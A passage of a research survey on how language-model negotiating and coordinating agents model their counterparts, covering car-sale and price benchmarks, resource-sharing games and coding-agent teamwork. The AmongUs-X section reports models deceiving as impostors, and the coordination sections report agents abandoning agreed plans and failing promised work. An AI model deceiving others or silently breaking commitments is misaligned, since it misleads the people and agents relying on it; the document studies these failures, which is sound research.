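Negotiating a single price also requires different knowledge from negotiating several issues. For a single price, the most useful fact is the counterpart's reservation value, and a small error can be costly. With several issues, a buyer may only need to know that the seller cares more about price than delivery to find a good trade, and can form that rough belief from a few offers. Perfect tracking may therefore help more with several issues than its small gains in TERMS-Bench suggest. It may also help less, because an agent with five issues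 to settle has more ways to misuse correct information.

The experiment also cannot measure projection of the kind Li and colleagues found, since there are no priorities to project. Asking questions is nearly useless too, because the instructions for GPT-5.2 forbid it to reveal the hidden values or add new facts. A buyer who asks why the price is so high will learn nothing reliable from the answer, though in a real negotiation asking is one of the main ways to correct a mistaken belief.

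The counterpart also has no beliefs about what the agent wants. It responds to offers by fixed rules, so the agent can't gain anything by correcting misunderstandings. Zhang and colleagues recognize that their results may not carry over to other kinds of negotiation, and name tests with people and negotiations over several issues as important next steps.

### Counterparts that deceive

The six families include some difficult negotiators, but none deliberately uses friendly messages to hide an aggressive stance. Taciturn and Strategic counterparts reveal nothing, and Adversarial ones sound hostile whatever their stance, which is usually aggressive.

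*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) also studies deception, using AmongUs-X, a test based on the video game Among Us. Crewmates carry out tasks on a map while impostors pretend to do the same and secretly kill them. In meetings, the players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject. Mirakhor had 21 language models play more than 8,700 games and asked them for their beliefs at fixed points during the meetings. The simulator recorded every player's location, so the researchers could check the players' alibis.

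The beliefs were well calibrated. When a player with calibrated beliefs gives a 70% probability that somebody is an impostor, that person is an impostor about 70% of the time. By contrast, the reader in the experiments by Li and colleagues was almost as confident when wrong as when right. But calibrated beliefs can still be uninformative. A crewmate who gave everybody the same probability of being an impostor could be perfectly calibrated without having any idea who it was.

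Mirakhor also rated the models by how often they won against other models. Crewmate ratings correlated strongly with how well the models detected impostors (0.81). Impostor ratings correlated only weakly with how well the models deceived the others (0.22) and somewhat more with how well they survived (0.47), so an impostor could apparently win without changing many minds. In games between copies of the same model, all 21 models had negative deception scores.

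It is hard to tell from these results how accurate an agent's beliefs would be against a good liar, since the liars in the game weren't very good. The same problem may affect the negotiations that Li and colleagues studied, where letting agents mislead each other made no clear difference to the joint value they lost. Among the open models in AmongUs-X, larger ones were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving. If newer models are better at deceiving, agents that can cope with today's deceptive counterparts may not cope with them.

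The crewmates also did better when meetings followed a debate in stages. When Mirakhor removed this structure, their accuracy in ejecting impostors fell by 21.6 percentage points. A validator for the players' statements reduced the crewmates' rate of hallucinations from 26.3% to 7.8%. Negotiating agents might benefit from similar measures, but they would have less evidence to check statements against. An impostor who lies about which room it was in may contradict what another player saw. But a buyer can't see a seller's preferences, so if the seller falsely claims that delivery matters most, only its later offers might expose the lie.

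## Why does knowing what the counterpart wants often fail to help?

Perfect beliefs about the counterpart did little for most agents in TERMS-Bench, but those agents negotiated only a price, so they could not trade one term for another. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce had agents settle ten terms of a car sale and gave some of them a list of the other side's priorities. The list made deals a little more efficient, but on average the agents that had it benefited little or not at all. When only the seller had the list, the buyer got the better deals.

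### A car sale with ten terms

The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, color and warranty. In every trial, a program drew new random weights for each side. The two sides always wanted opposite things on price, but their favorite models or colors could match. Scores ran from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

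Both agents ran on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. The car sale appears to be the same one that Venkit and colleagues describe, so the two papers probably aren't independent evidence.

The list sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. It came with advice on how to exploit them: concede what the other side wants only in return for something valuable, and leave it just enough to accept. The researchers ran 100 trials for each way of handing out the list:

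| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Giving the list only to the seller raised the buyer's average score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. The buyer's gains are clearly larger than chance would explain, but the seller's losses are not. The safest reading is that the list helped the buyer but not the seller who had it. When only the buyer had the list, its own score barely changed with either model.

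These averages seem to leave out the failed negotiations, because the reported margins of error are too small for data with so many zeros. Counting each failure as zero for both sides changes the Qwen results a good deal. Giving the list only to the seller then barely changes the buyer's average (from 0.57 to 0.56) and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. But the failure rates were noisy. Without lists, 13% of negotiations failed in the first experiment, but only 5% failed in 100 more trials with nominally the same setup in a second experiment. With DeepSeek-R1, about a tenth of negotiations failed whether or not the seller had the list, and the buyer still gains after the correction.

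### What the agents knew

The sellers may have ignored the list. To check, Cosentino and colleagues had a language model extract every belief about the other side from the reasoning that agents wrote before each message. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's top five priorities and the right direction, such as a lower price.

By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of informed buyers' beliefs were correct. Informed sellers took longer to reach that level. One informed buyer noted on its first turn that the seller wanted a higher price, preferred sedans and liked annual service, which were the seller's top three priorities.

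This is weaker evidence of counterpart modeling than it sounds, because these agents' prompts listed what the counterpart wanted. Agents without the list also did better than chance, but not as well. The result does rule out the simplest explanation, that the agents didn't know what the other side wanted. In a real negotiation an agent gets no such list, so it could easily misjudge its counterpart, as the reader in Li and colleagues' study did about half the time, and then also fail to use the part it got right.

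### Concessions and what they bring

The study uses two measures to find out whether agents traded or simply gave things away. The first is the concession towards the counterpart, which is how far a new offer moves in the direction the agent believes the other side wants:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d*_f × Δ_f)

The sum covers every term *f* that the agent mentions when it reasons about the other side. *d*_f is 1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of that term and −1 if it wants less. Δ_f is how much the agent's offer on that term has changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

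The second measure, own gain, is how far the same offer moves towards what the agent itself wants on its *K* most important terms:

*g* = (1 ÷ *K*) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

Here sign(θ_k) is 1 if the agent wants more of term *k* and −1 if it wants less.

Suppose the buyer and seller from the first example are considering a three-year contract with price and delivery both set halfway, which is worth 60 points to each. The seller believes the buyer wants faster delivery, so it offers the fastest delivery at the same price. Delivery time falls from 0.5 to 0, which makes the concession (−1) × (−0.5), or 0.5. If price and delivery are the seller's two priorities, its gain is ½ × (0 − 0.5), or −0.25.

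The seller could instead ask for a high price in return. Its concession is still 0.5, because moving the price against the buyer's wishes adds nothing to the sum. Its own gain is now ½ × (0.5 − 0.5), or 0.

| Seller's new offer | Concession | Own gain | Seller's points | Buyer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery, same price | 0.5 | −0.25 | 45 | 85 |
| Fast delivery, high price | 0.5 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

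In the car sale, an agent's own gain was typically near zero or negative on turns when it conceded. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that agents conceded without getting enough in return.

The example shows a problem with this conclusion. The second offer leads to the best joint deal available, and the seller gains 10 points from it. Yet its measured own gain is zero, because the measure treats equal moves on price and delivery as equally valuable, although price is worth far more to the seller. The measure is also calculated one offer at a time. An agent that opens with its favorite deal can only move to deals that are worse for it, so even a skilled negotiator would often have a negative own gain.

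Comparisons between conditions are more convincing, since the same flaws affect both sides. Sellers and buyers each got the least in return for their concessions when only they had the list. The pattern was less clear with DeepSeek-R1, whose sellers lost the most on these turns both when only they had the list and when nobody had it.

The final deals are stronger evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who conceded didn't get a noticeably higher price. These choices made up more than half of a deal's value to the buyer, while price made up only 17%, so a seller who knew this could have charged more for agreeing to them.

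### The pull of the first price

In 123 deals for a sedan, the first price anyone mentioned strongly predicted the final price, while how much each side cared about price was only weakly related to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, when an early number becomes the reference point for what follows. If the agents had been trading on their priorities, sellers who cared most about price should have got more for the car and given up something else.

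Some of this anchoring may come from the rules. When an agent didn't mention a term, the software copied it from the previous offer, so an early price stayed in place until an agent challenged it.

Whoever names the first price can also benefit from anchoring. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 price negotiations among five models. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It took 77% of the surplus, compared with 50% to 73% for the others, and closed the most deals. It then conceded faster than any other seller, so the high opening didn't scare buyers away. An agent can do well by opening high and coming down at the right moment without knowing the buyer's limit, which may be one reason why better information about the counterpart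 makes so little difference.

### Making the agents trade

A reminder might be enough to help agents that know what the other side wants but fail to ask for anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by making both agents fill in a give-and-ask template before each offer. Each agent had to name something it could concede with little loss, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two.

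| | Distance from the Pareto frontier | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| No list, no template | 0.084 | 5% |
| No list, template | 0.095 | 5% |
| List for both, no template | 0.053 | 13% |
| List for both, template | 0.058 | 20% |

The template didn't bring deals closer to the Pareto frontier, whether or not the agents had the list. Among agents with the list, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20% with the template. That increase could easily be due to chance, and with DeepSeek-R1 the share rose only from 11% to 13%. So the template probably didn't help, but there is only weak evidence that it did harm.

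One exchange suggests why. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for $7,000 for its old car. The seller replied that it could include accessories, but only if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each proposal makes sense by itself, but the seller took back what the buyer had asked for and made no use of the down payment.

The template has a step for proposing a trade but none for answering one the counterpart has already proposed. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence against this template than against planning in general. An agent that compared several packages and predicted the reply to each would be planning in a quite different way.

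### Why would a seller give so much away?

One possible cause is the training that makes chatbots pleasant. Companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes that this training also leads agents to concede too early, even when their reasoning is sound. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, by Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft, also attributes the problem to habits from this training, and reports that leading models routinely gave up contested positions after a little resistance.

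But agreeableness alone can't explain the car sale. Qwen's sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while its buyers tended to do the opposite, even though both ran on the same model. DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating in both roles. The instructions also encouraged compromise. Alongside the advice on exploiting the list, every agent's prompt included the line "Making a deal is important!" and a suggestion to consider accepting any reasonable offer.

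The role a model is assigned may affect what it concedes. Car buyers usually pick the color, and dealers don't mind which they choose. A model trained on thousands of such conversations may concede on color when it plays the seller, even if its instructions give it points for blue. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so by calling the two sides "party A" and "party B" instead of "buyer" and "seller".

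Sellers sometimes do better than buyers. They took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing that Bergemann and colleagues tested, although they had the advantage of naming the first price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over the quantity and price of a supply order. When a model played against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% for Google's and 40% for OpenAI's. As a seller against other companies' leading models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus.

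So the main Salesforce experiment used a model from a family whose models negotiate poorly as sellers. The replication may have had the same problem, since an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, was the weakest seller in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. The buyer's advantage in the car sale may reflect these two families as much as language models in general.

Part of that advantage may come from the scoring, which measured each side against its own permitted range. For a sedan, the buyer's range was $20,000 to $45,000 and the seller's was $25,000 to $55,000. A price of $35,000 is the midpoint of their shared range, but it is 40% of the way from the buyer's worst price to its best and 33% of the way for the seller. An even split could therefore look like a win for the buyer, but the scoring wouldn't explain why the buyer's score rose when the seller got the list.

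The list also left out how much each item was worth to the buyer and how much the seller could ask before the buyer walked away. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5 improved greatly only after it learned the counterpart's exact reservation value. The missing detail might therefore explain why the seller gained so little, but not why it charged nothing for things it knew the buyer badly wanted. Giving the seller the buyer's exact weights would show how much the missing detail matters, and giving it a false list would test whether it simply hands over whatever is listed.

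### Is it a failure if the pair does better?

Cosentino and colleagues compare their agents with a negotiator that takes as much as it can while still leaving the other side barely willing to sign. This is a harsh standard, and many companies wouldn't want their agents to treat a regular supplier this way.

The information did help by a less demanding standard, the efficiency of the deals. When both agents had the list, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 with Qwen and from 1.051 to 1.120 with DeepSeek-R1. Informed agents' deals were also closer to the Pareto frontier with both models. The agents must therefore have made some use of what they knew.

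*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people did, even though they tended to make generous proposals designed to win acceptance.

Even so, a company that hires an agent to sell cars has reason to complain if the information it paid for benefits its customers instead. In the example, the seller could have been generous and still done well, because asking for a high price in return for fast delivery leaves both sides better off.

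### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the car sale with newer models that are given the other side's priorities. The closest evidence is in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), which tested sellers in negotiations over seven to ten issues, including a car sale. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 0.52 and 0.50 as sellers, on a scale where 1 is the seller's ideal deal and a failed negotiation carries a 0.3 penalty. An untrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, a far smaller model, scored 0.53. More capable models don't automatically get better deals, but these sellers weren't given the buyer's priorities, so the result doesn't show how they would have used them.

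Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *The Price of Thought*. They compared models with reasoning switched on and off in three negotiation games. In the English version of a game about dividing up items, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 32 to 88 out of 100. They see such gains as evidence that the models really adapt their strategy.

However, the scores rewarded efficient joint deals and following the rules, and each model played with a copy of itself. The gains show that reasoning helps two agents find a good deal together, but they don't show that it helps either agent get a better deal for itself. Both models in the Salesforce car sale already reasoned before every message, so a lack of reasoning can't explain that result.

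### Training on whole negotiations

Training a model to write one good reply at a time does little to teach it when to hold out for a better deal. Several groups have therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many complete negotiations and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to bargain as a buyer over Amazon products. Before training, it opened close to the most it could pay. It first learned to open very low, which led to deadlock, and then learned to defend its low offers and concede when necessary. By the end, it captured more surplus than leading models over ten times its size.

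However, the reward has to be right. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small models to imitate good negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then recovered the lost deals but gave up some of the surplus, because the reward didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

When price is the only issue, training can teach an agent to claim a larger share but not to give way on one issue in return for another. Agents could do both in Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiations, and training improved most of the Gemma sellers. The 12-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.53 to 0.60 in the better of two training runs.

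The two largest models made most of their gains on issues where the sides wanted opposite things. In the runs that changed the models less at each step, buyers lost about 90% as much as sellers gained, so the overall value of the deals hardly changed. In the runs that changed the models more at each step, buyers lost only about half as much as sellers gained, so the deals were worth more overall.

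These sellers had also learned to name terms straight away. After training with larger steps, the 12-billion-parameter model named terms in 77% of its opening messages, up from 2%, and the largest model did so almost every time. The opening terms strongly favored the seller, and the sellers gave up only part of that advantage by the final deal. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether the openings caused the gains, because another model gained just as much but rarely opened this way. On the car sale, which the models hadn't seen in training, most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

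Hua and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on six games, one at a time, and rewarded it only for the final outcome. In a job negotiation over five issues, its score rose from 0.48 to 0.59, matching GPT-5.5. In a marketplace game about price, its score rose from 0.17 to 0.84, still below GPT-5.5's 0.99. The share of the buyer's opening offers that were below its target price rose from 3% before training to 78% afterwards.

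They also taught the model to reason in three steps: infer what the counterpart wants, choose an action, and predict the counterpart's next move. Asking for these steps in a prompt didn't help, but training on examples of the reasoning worked better than training on the actions alone. Of the two theory-of-mind skills involved, predicting the next move was linked to better results, but inferring the counterpart's preferences was not.

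The informed sellers may have lacked the ability to predict how the buyer would respond to an offer. A seller who knows that the buyer wants fast delivery still has to judge whether the buyer will pay a high price for it, make a counteroffer or walk away. The buyer's list of priorities isn't enough to predict this, and an agent that can't predict it may settle for the offer the buyer is most likely to accept.

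## How do misaligned counterpart models lead to failed coordination?

Two agents can lose an entire deal when one has a wrong model of the other. In Yao and colleagues' resource game, two agents earned nothing if together they ordered more of any resource than was available. This happened more than twice as often when the agents had conflicting beliefs about the game or about each other. But showing each agent the other's projects prevented only about a third of these failures. Agents also broke plans they had agreed on, about as often when they knew what the other side needed as when they didn't.

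### Two agents and one pool

In each round, both agents have $18 to spend on a shared pool of resources, such as 10 wood at $1 a unit, 10 stone at $1.50 and 6 gold at $3. Each agent has three private projects that turn resources into points, and it can run a project as often as its resources allow. Each agent can buy at most two kinds of resource, and leftover money is worthless. The agents talk for up to five turns, then place their orders separately.

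Yao and colleagues ran 720 four-round games (2,880 rounds) with every pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including each model with a copy of itself. They also varied whether the agents kept the same partner and whether their projects changed between rounds.

One scenario gave the agents these projects:

| Agent A needs | A earns | Agent B needs | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
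| 3 stone | 9 | 1 wood and 3 stone | 9 |
| 2 gold and 3 stone | 4 | 2 stone | 4 |
| 2 gold and 1 wood | 1 | 3 gold | 1 |

Both agents mainly want stone. These are the most points they can earn from three ways of dividing it:

| Stone for A | Stone for B | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |

The even split looks fair, but it leaves A with two units of stone it can't use, because A needs stone in threes. B has to know this to find a better split.

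Yao and colleagues rated each scenario by how compatible the agents' goals were. Their ratings match the best joint total divided by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole pool to itself. Here that is 29 ÷ (27 + 27), or 0.54. They used scenarios rated about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, where 1.0 means both agents can get their best result at once.

The study's two main measures of success are efficiency, which is the pair's points as a share of the best possible total, and whether a round is optimal, meaning the pair reaches that total exactly. In the stone scenario, an optimal round leaves one agent with only 2 points, although each agent's instructions are to maximize its own reward. An agent could sensibly refuse, so missing the optimum isn't always a failure to coordinate. Agents with fully compatible goals don't have this reason to miss it. The agents in the stone scenario could have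 taken turns earning more, but when the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time.

### Planning alone and in silence

Every model had solved these scenarios alone, but a model working alone has nobody to persuade or trust.

Yao and colleagues also ran games in which the agents couldn't talk. These were the efficiencies when agents kept the same partner:

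| Model | Goals in conflict, talking | Goals in conflict, silent | Compatible goals, talking | Compatible goals, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 72% | 22% | 96% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 12% | 92% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65% | 17% | 75% | 63% |

When the agents' goals conflicted most, letting them talk more than tripled efficiency for every model. The messages clearly helped the agents avoid ordering the same things, but the pairs still wasted about a third of the available points in these games.

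### Conflicting beliefs

To find out what went wrong in the conversations, Yao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read every game and label each round. A round counted as "misaligned mental models" only if both agents made a concrete proposal, claim, correction or order, and these revealed incompatible assumptions about the rules, the resource limits, what a project or partner needed, or which plans were feasible. The agents also had to leave the mismatch unresolved in that round.

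The instructions excluded ordinary conflicts, in which both agents understood the situation but wanted the same scarce resource. The label therefore covers misunderstandings, but it doesn't exactly match a misaligned counterpart model, because it includes mistakes about the rules of the game and misses cases where an agent misjudges what its partner needs without showing it.

In one round that got the label, agent A wrote that its rules required two stone for project C. Agent B, whose rules required five gold and one wood, replied that its own project C needed gold, not stone. The judge concluded that each agent had treated its own description as authoritative, and that the two never established which plans were possible.

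Both descriptions were correct. The experimenters had given each side's projects the same three names, so A's project C was different from B's. Although the instructions told each agent that the other party's projects had different requirements, the agents seem to have assumed that their partner's projects were the same as their own, a form of projection. In another published excerpt, an agent told its partner that the partner's descriptions didn't match the rule sheet and asked which rules it was using. The shared names may therefore have caused some of the misalignment in the study, and giving the six projects different names would show how much.

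The label for conflicting beliefs applied to 21.4% of all rounds, but to 38.8% of those in which the orders exceeded the supply. These figures imply that the agents ordered too much in about 28% of the rounds with the label and 12% of the others. The agents still reached the optimum in roughly four in ten rounds with the label, perhaps because they disagreed about something that didn't affect their orders.

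The labels are only moderately reliable. People also labeled 40 of the rounds, and their labels matched Gemini's on 31 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Of the 15 rounds that Gemini labeled as misaligned, people labeled 11 the same way. Gemini also had access to each round's outcome, which may have made it more likely to label failed rounds as misaligned. Using a judge without access to the outcomes would be a fairer test of the link between misalignment and failure.

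### Agreements that agents abandon

A second label, "agreement abandonment", applied to 17.1% of rounds and to 41.7% of rounds with excess orders. A round received this label when an agent made a specific public commitment and then ordered something materially different without warning its partner. The partner didn't have to accept the commitment, as long as it could reasonably have planned around it.

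In one game, Qwen and Claude seem to have had the projects from the stone scenario. Qwen proposed to take six stone and two or three gold. Claude agreed to take four stone and some wood, and placed its order. If Qwen had kept to the plan, they could have earned 18 and 9 points, or 27 of a possible 29. Instead, Qwen calculated that it could earn 27 points by itself with more stone, and ordered all ten stone. Together they ordered 14, so both earned nothing.

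This looks like greed, but Qwen also misread the situation. It had information that Claude was buying stone, yet still told Claude to use "the remaining stone" when there would be none. Adding up the two orders would have shown that Qwen's own plan was worth nothing. So a broken agreement can involve a mistake about the partner's plans as well as a failure to keep a promise.

In another game, an agent proposed to take two stone and eight wood, leaving its partner eight stone and two wood. The partner accepted. The first agent then worked out its order from scratch and bought ten wood, so the pair needed 12 wood when only 10 were available. Yao and colleagues call this proposer amnesia and say that the agent's reasoning didn't refer to the agreement. But the agent assumed that its partner had taken five to eight stone "as discussed", so it appears to have remembered the agreement about stone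 but not the one about wood.

When an agent breaks an agreement, it also makes the other agent's model of it wrong. Claude had good reason to expect Qwen to buy six stone, and reading Qwen's messages more carefully wouldn't have prevented the failure. Claude could have protected itself only by asking for something it could check or by waiting for Qwen to order first.

### What happened when agents could see each other's projects

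If agents fail because they don't know what their partner needs, telling them should help. Yao and colleagues tested this in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the pairing of different models that did worst when goals conflicted. Before the talks began, each agent received a description of both sides' projects:

| Measure | Own projects only | Both sides' projects |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
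| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds with excess orders | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Optimal rounds | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor plans repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Misunderstandings almost disappeared, and efficiency rose. By a rough calculation, two thirds of that gain came from fewer rounds in which both agents earned nothing. Equal splits that wasted points also fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds.

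The share of optimal rounds did not improve, however, and fell from 69.4% to 64.4% even when the agents' goals were fully compatible. The agents tended to stick to an early plan, and after a round that earned less than it could have, they were twice as likely to repeat exactly the same orders. This doubling is based on few cases, because only 339 rounds in the main experiment, spread over six pairings, gave agents a chance to make this mistake.

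Agents broke almost as many agreements when they could see each other's needs as when they could not, so misjudging those needs does not seem to be the main reason they broke them. Agents can evidently know what their partner needs, agree on a suitable plan and still not carry it out.

The fall in misunderstandings calls for some caution. The agents had different projects with the same names, and seeing both lists would have shown them this. Some of the fall may therefore come from clearing up that confusion, which wouldn't arise between a buyer and a seller.

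The other reason is that the agents may not have fully learned their partner's goals. Yao and colleagues report a separate test of 12 games that "additionally" revealed each agent's rewards, so the main test seems to have revealed what the projects required but not what they were worth. In the separate test, 64.6% of rounds were optimal, the highest share in the study. But 48 rounds are too few to be sure of the improvement, so it remains unclear whether agents would coordinate much better if they knew what their partner wanted most, and not just which resources it could use.

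Yao and colleagues propose, but did not test, state tracking to reduce misunderstandings and commitment aids to help agents keep their agreements. A record of Claude's needs might have reminded Qwen that Claude's plan depended on four stone, but Qwen could still have ordered all ten. A commitment aid could compare the order with the agreed split and require Qwen to correct the order or warn Claude.

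It did test two simpler instructions, in games between Qwen and Claude with conflicting goals. The share of optimal rounds was 20.7% without either instruction, 28.8% when agents were told to share the details of their projects, and 16.3% when they were told to reason about their partner's goals instead. Yao and colleagues say the second instruction backfired, but each test had only 20 games, and the drop from 20.7% to 16.3% amounts to three or four rounds.

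### Three stages of a joint plan

*When Plans Collide* uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared intentions to divide joint planning into three stages. The paper describes a game with the same design and much the same results as these experiments, so it is probably another analysis of them rather than independent evidence.

In the first stage, mutual responsiveness, each agent learns what it needs to know about its partner. For the buyer and seller, that means learning that the buyer cares most about delivery and the seller about price. In the next stage, joint plan formation, they agree to exchange a high price for fast delivery. In the last stage, subplan execution, each does its part, and the seller's agent books the fast delivery.

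Agents typically disclose too little in the first stage, settle on uninformed proposals in the second and abandon the agreed plan in the third. If every stage has to succeed, improving only one may achieve little. For example, if each stage succeeds 80% of the time, the pair succeeds about 51% of the time, and a perfect first stage raises this only to 64%.

But if this simple version were right, there should still have been more optimal rounds once the agents could see each other's projects, and there weren't. The stages may affect one another. Agents with all the information at the start may see less reason to keep talking, and so commit to a mediocre plan.

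Agents may also have been less secretive than the first stage suggests. In the games that Yao and colleagues labeled, at least one agent volunteered details of its projects in 53% of optimal rounds, 57% of rounds with excess orders and 60% of the remaining rounds. These figures don't show that disclosure is useless, because pairs may disclose more when they are struggling. But they suggest that many pairs failed despite sharing a good deal.

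### Coding agents that ignore what their partner has said

Negotiators sometimes have reasons to hide their plans or break their word. Agents working together on software usually don't, yet they make similar mistakes.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent added a different feature to the same software, working on a separate copy that its partner couldn't see. The agents could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features.

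Human developers can divide the work with far fewer failures. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed to combine the features about half the time.

To find the causes, the researchers read the records of 50 failures:

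| Main cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent clearly described its work, but its partner acted as if that work didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents shared too little or left questions unanswered |

The first category is the closest to a misaligned counterpart model, although it concerns the partner's actions rather than its goals. In one failure, both agents had announced exactly what they would change, but A proceeded as if B's code wouldn't be there. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes another exchange, in which A warned B not to add a certain section to its copy because the two versions would clash. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's code. B repeated the contents of the warning but did the opposite of what A had asked.

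Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. It teaches models to require evidence for what people tell them, which protects them from being misled. But an agent that can't see its partner's copy can't check claims about it, and may therefore give them too little weight. This is only a hypothesis, and making agents more trusting would be risky in a negotiation, where the other side may be bluffing. Agents also need to act on their judgments about whom to trust. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found that agents in repeated negotiations judged their partners accurately but made little use of those judgments without guidance.

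More recent models still have trouble coordinating. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of requests that required conflicting changes to the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants the option to sort it in reverse. A good programmer can satisfy both requests, but two solutions written separately may each replace the same line.

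| Arrangement | Both requests satisfied |
|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% to 32% |
| The same, with each also given the other's request | 56% |

Here, telling each agent exactly what its partner had to do closed most of the gap, whereas ordinary messages closed at most about a third of it. Accurate counterpart models may not explain all of this improvement, because the agents with both requests were also told to solve the two problems together. They gained a shared goal along with the information, which makes it hard to compare this result with the apparently much weaker one in the resource game. A buyer's agent can't adopt the seller's goals in the same way. The improvement was also smaller for six combinations of open models and coding software, which averaged 48% with both requests,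 compared with 60% for one agent working alone.

Some pairs agreed on a correct design and tried to follow it, but still failed because they used different variable names or quotation marks, or because each left the merging to the other. Mediratta and colleagues distinguish these failures from the broken commitments in CooperBench. An aid that only reminded these agents of their agreement probably wouldn't have helped, because the agreement was too vague about who would do what.

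### Kinds of misalignment in human teams

Research on human teams offers a more detailed way to describe these errors. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, distinguish four kinds of mismatch between what team members believe. The examples here apply them to the buyer and seller:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One side believes something and the other believes the opposite | The buyer thinks they have settled on fast delivery, and the seller thinks they haven't |
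| Omission | One side lacks a belief that the other has | The seller doesn't know that the buyer has a deadline |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms or contradicts the belief | The buyer thinks the seller has another customer waiting |
| False belief | The facts contradict the belief | The buyer thinks the seller wants a short contract |

They applied these categories to 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One player had written descriptions of the targets, and the other had the binoculars needed to find them. A language model found 1,447 mismatches in their conversations, most of them omissions. Unsupported and false beliefs were rare.

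Under this scheme, the label that Yao and colleagues used mostly captures contradictions, because it requires both agents to reveal incompatible assumptions. It would miss many omissions, the most common problem among the human pairs. The true share of rounds in which an agent lacked important information about its partner may therefore be well above 21.4%.

Omissions are harder to interpret in a negotiation, where each side keeps some things private on purpose. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* ranks omissions as the least severe of the four types because they leave a gap instead of adding an error. That ranking makes sense for a team whose members can ask each other, but one gap can be enough for a buyer and seller to miss the trade between price and delivery.

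The second paper also tested how well language models track a team's beliefs. In six recorded conversations, one person searched a building while another gave directions from an incomplete map. After every remark, a model wrote down what each person believed, wanted and had committed to. The researchers compared these notes with a record made by people who had also watched video of the search.

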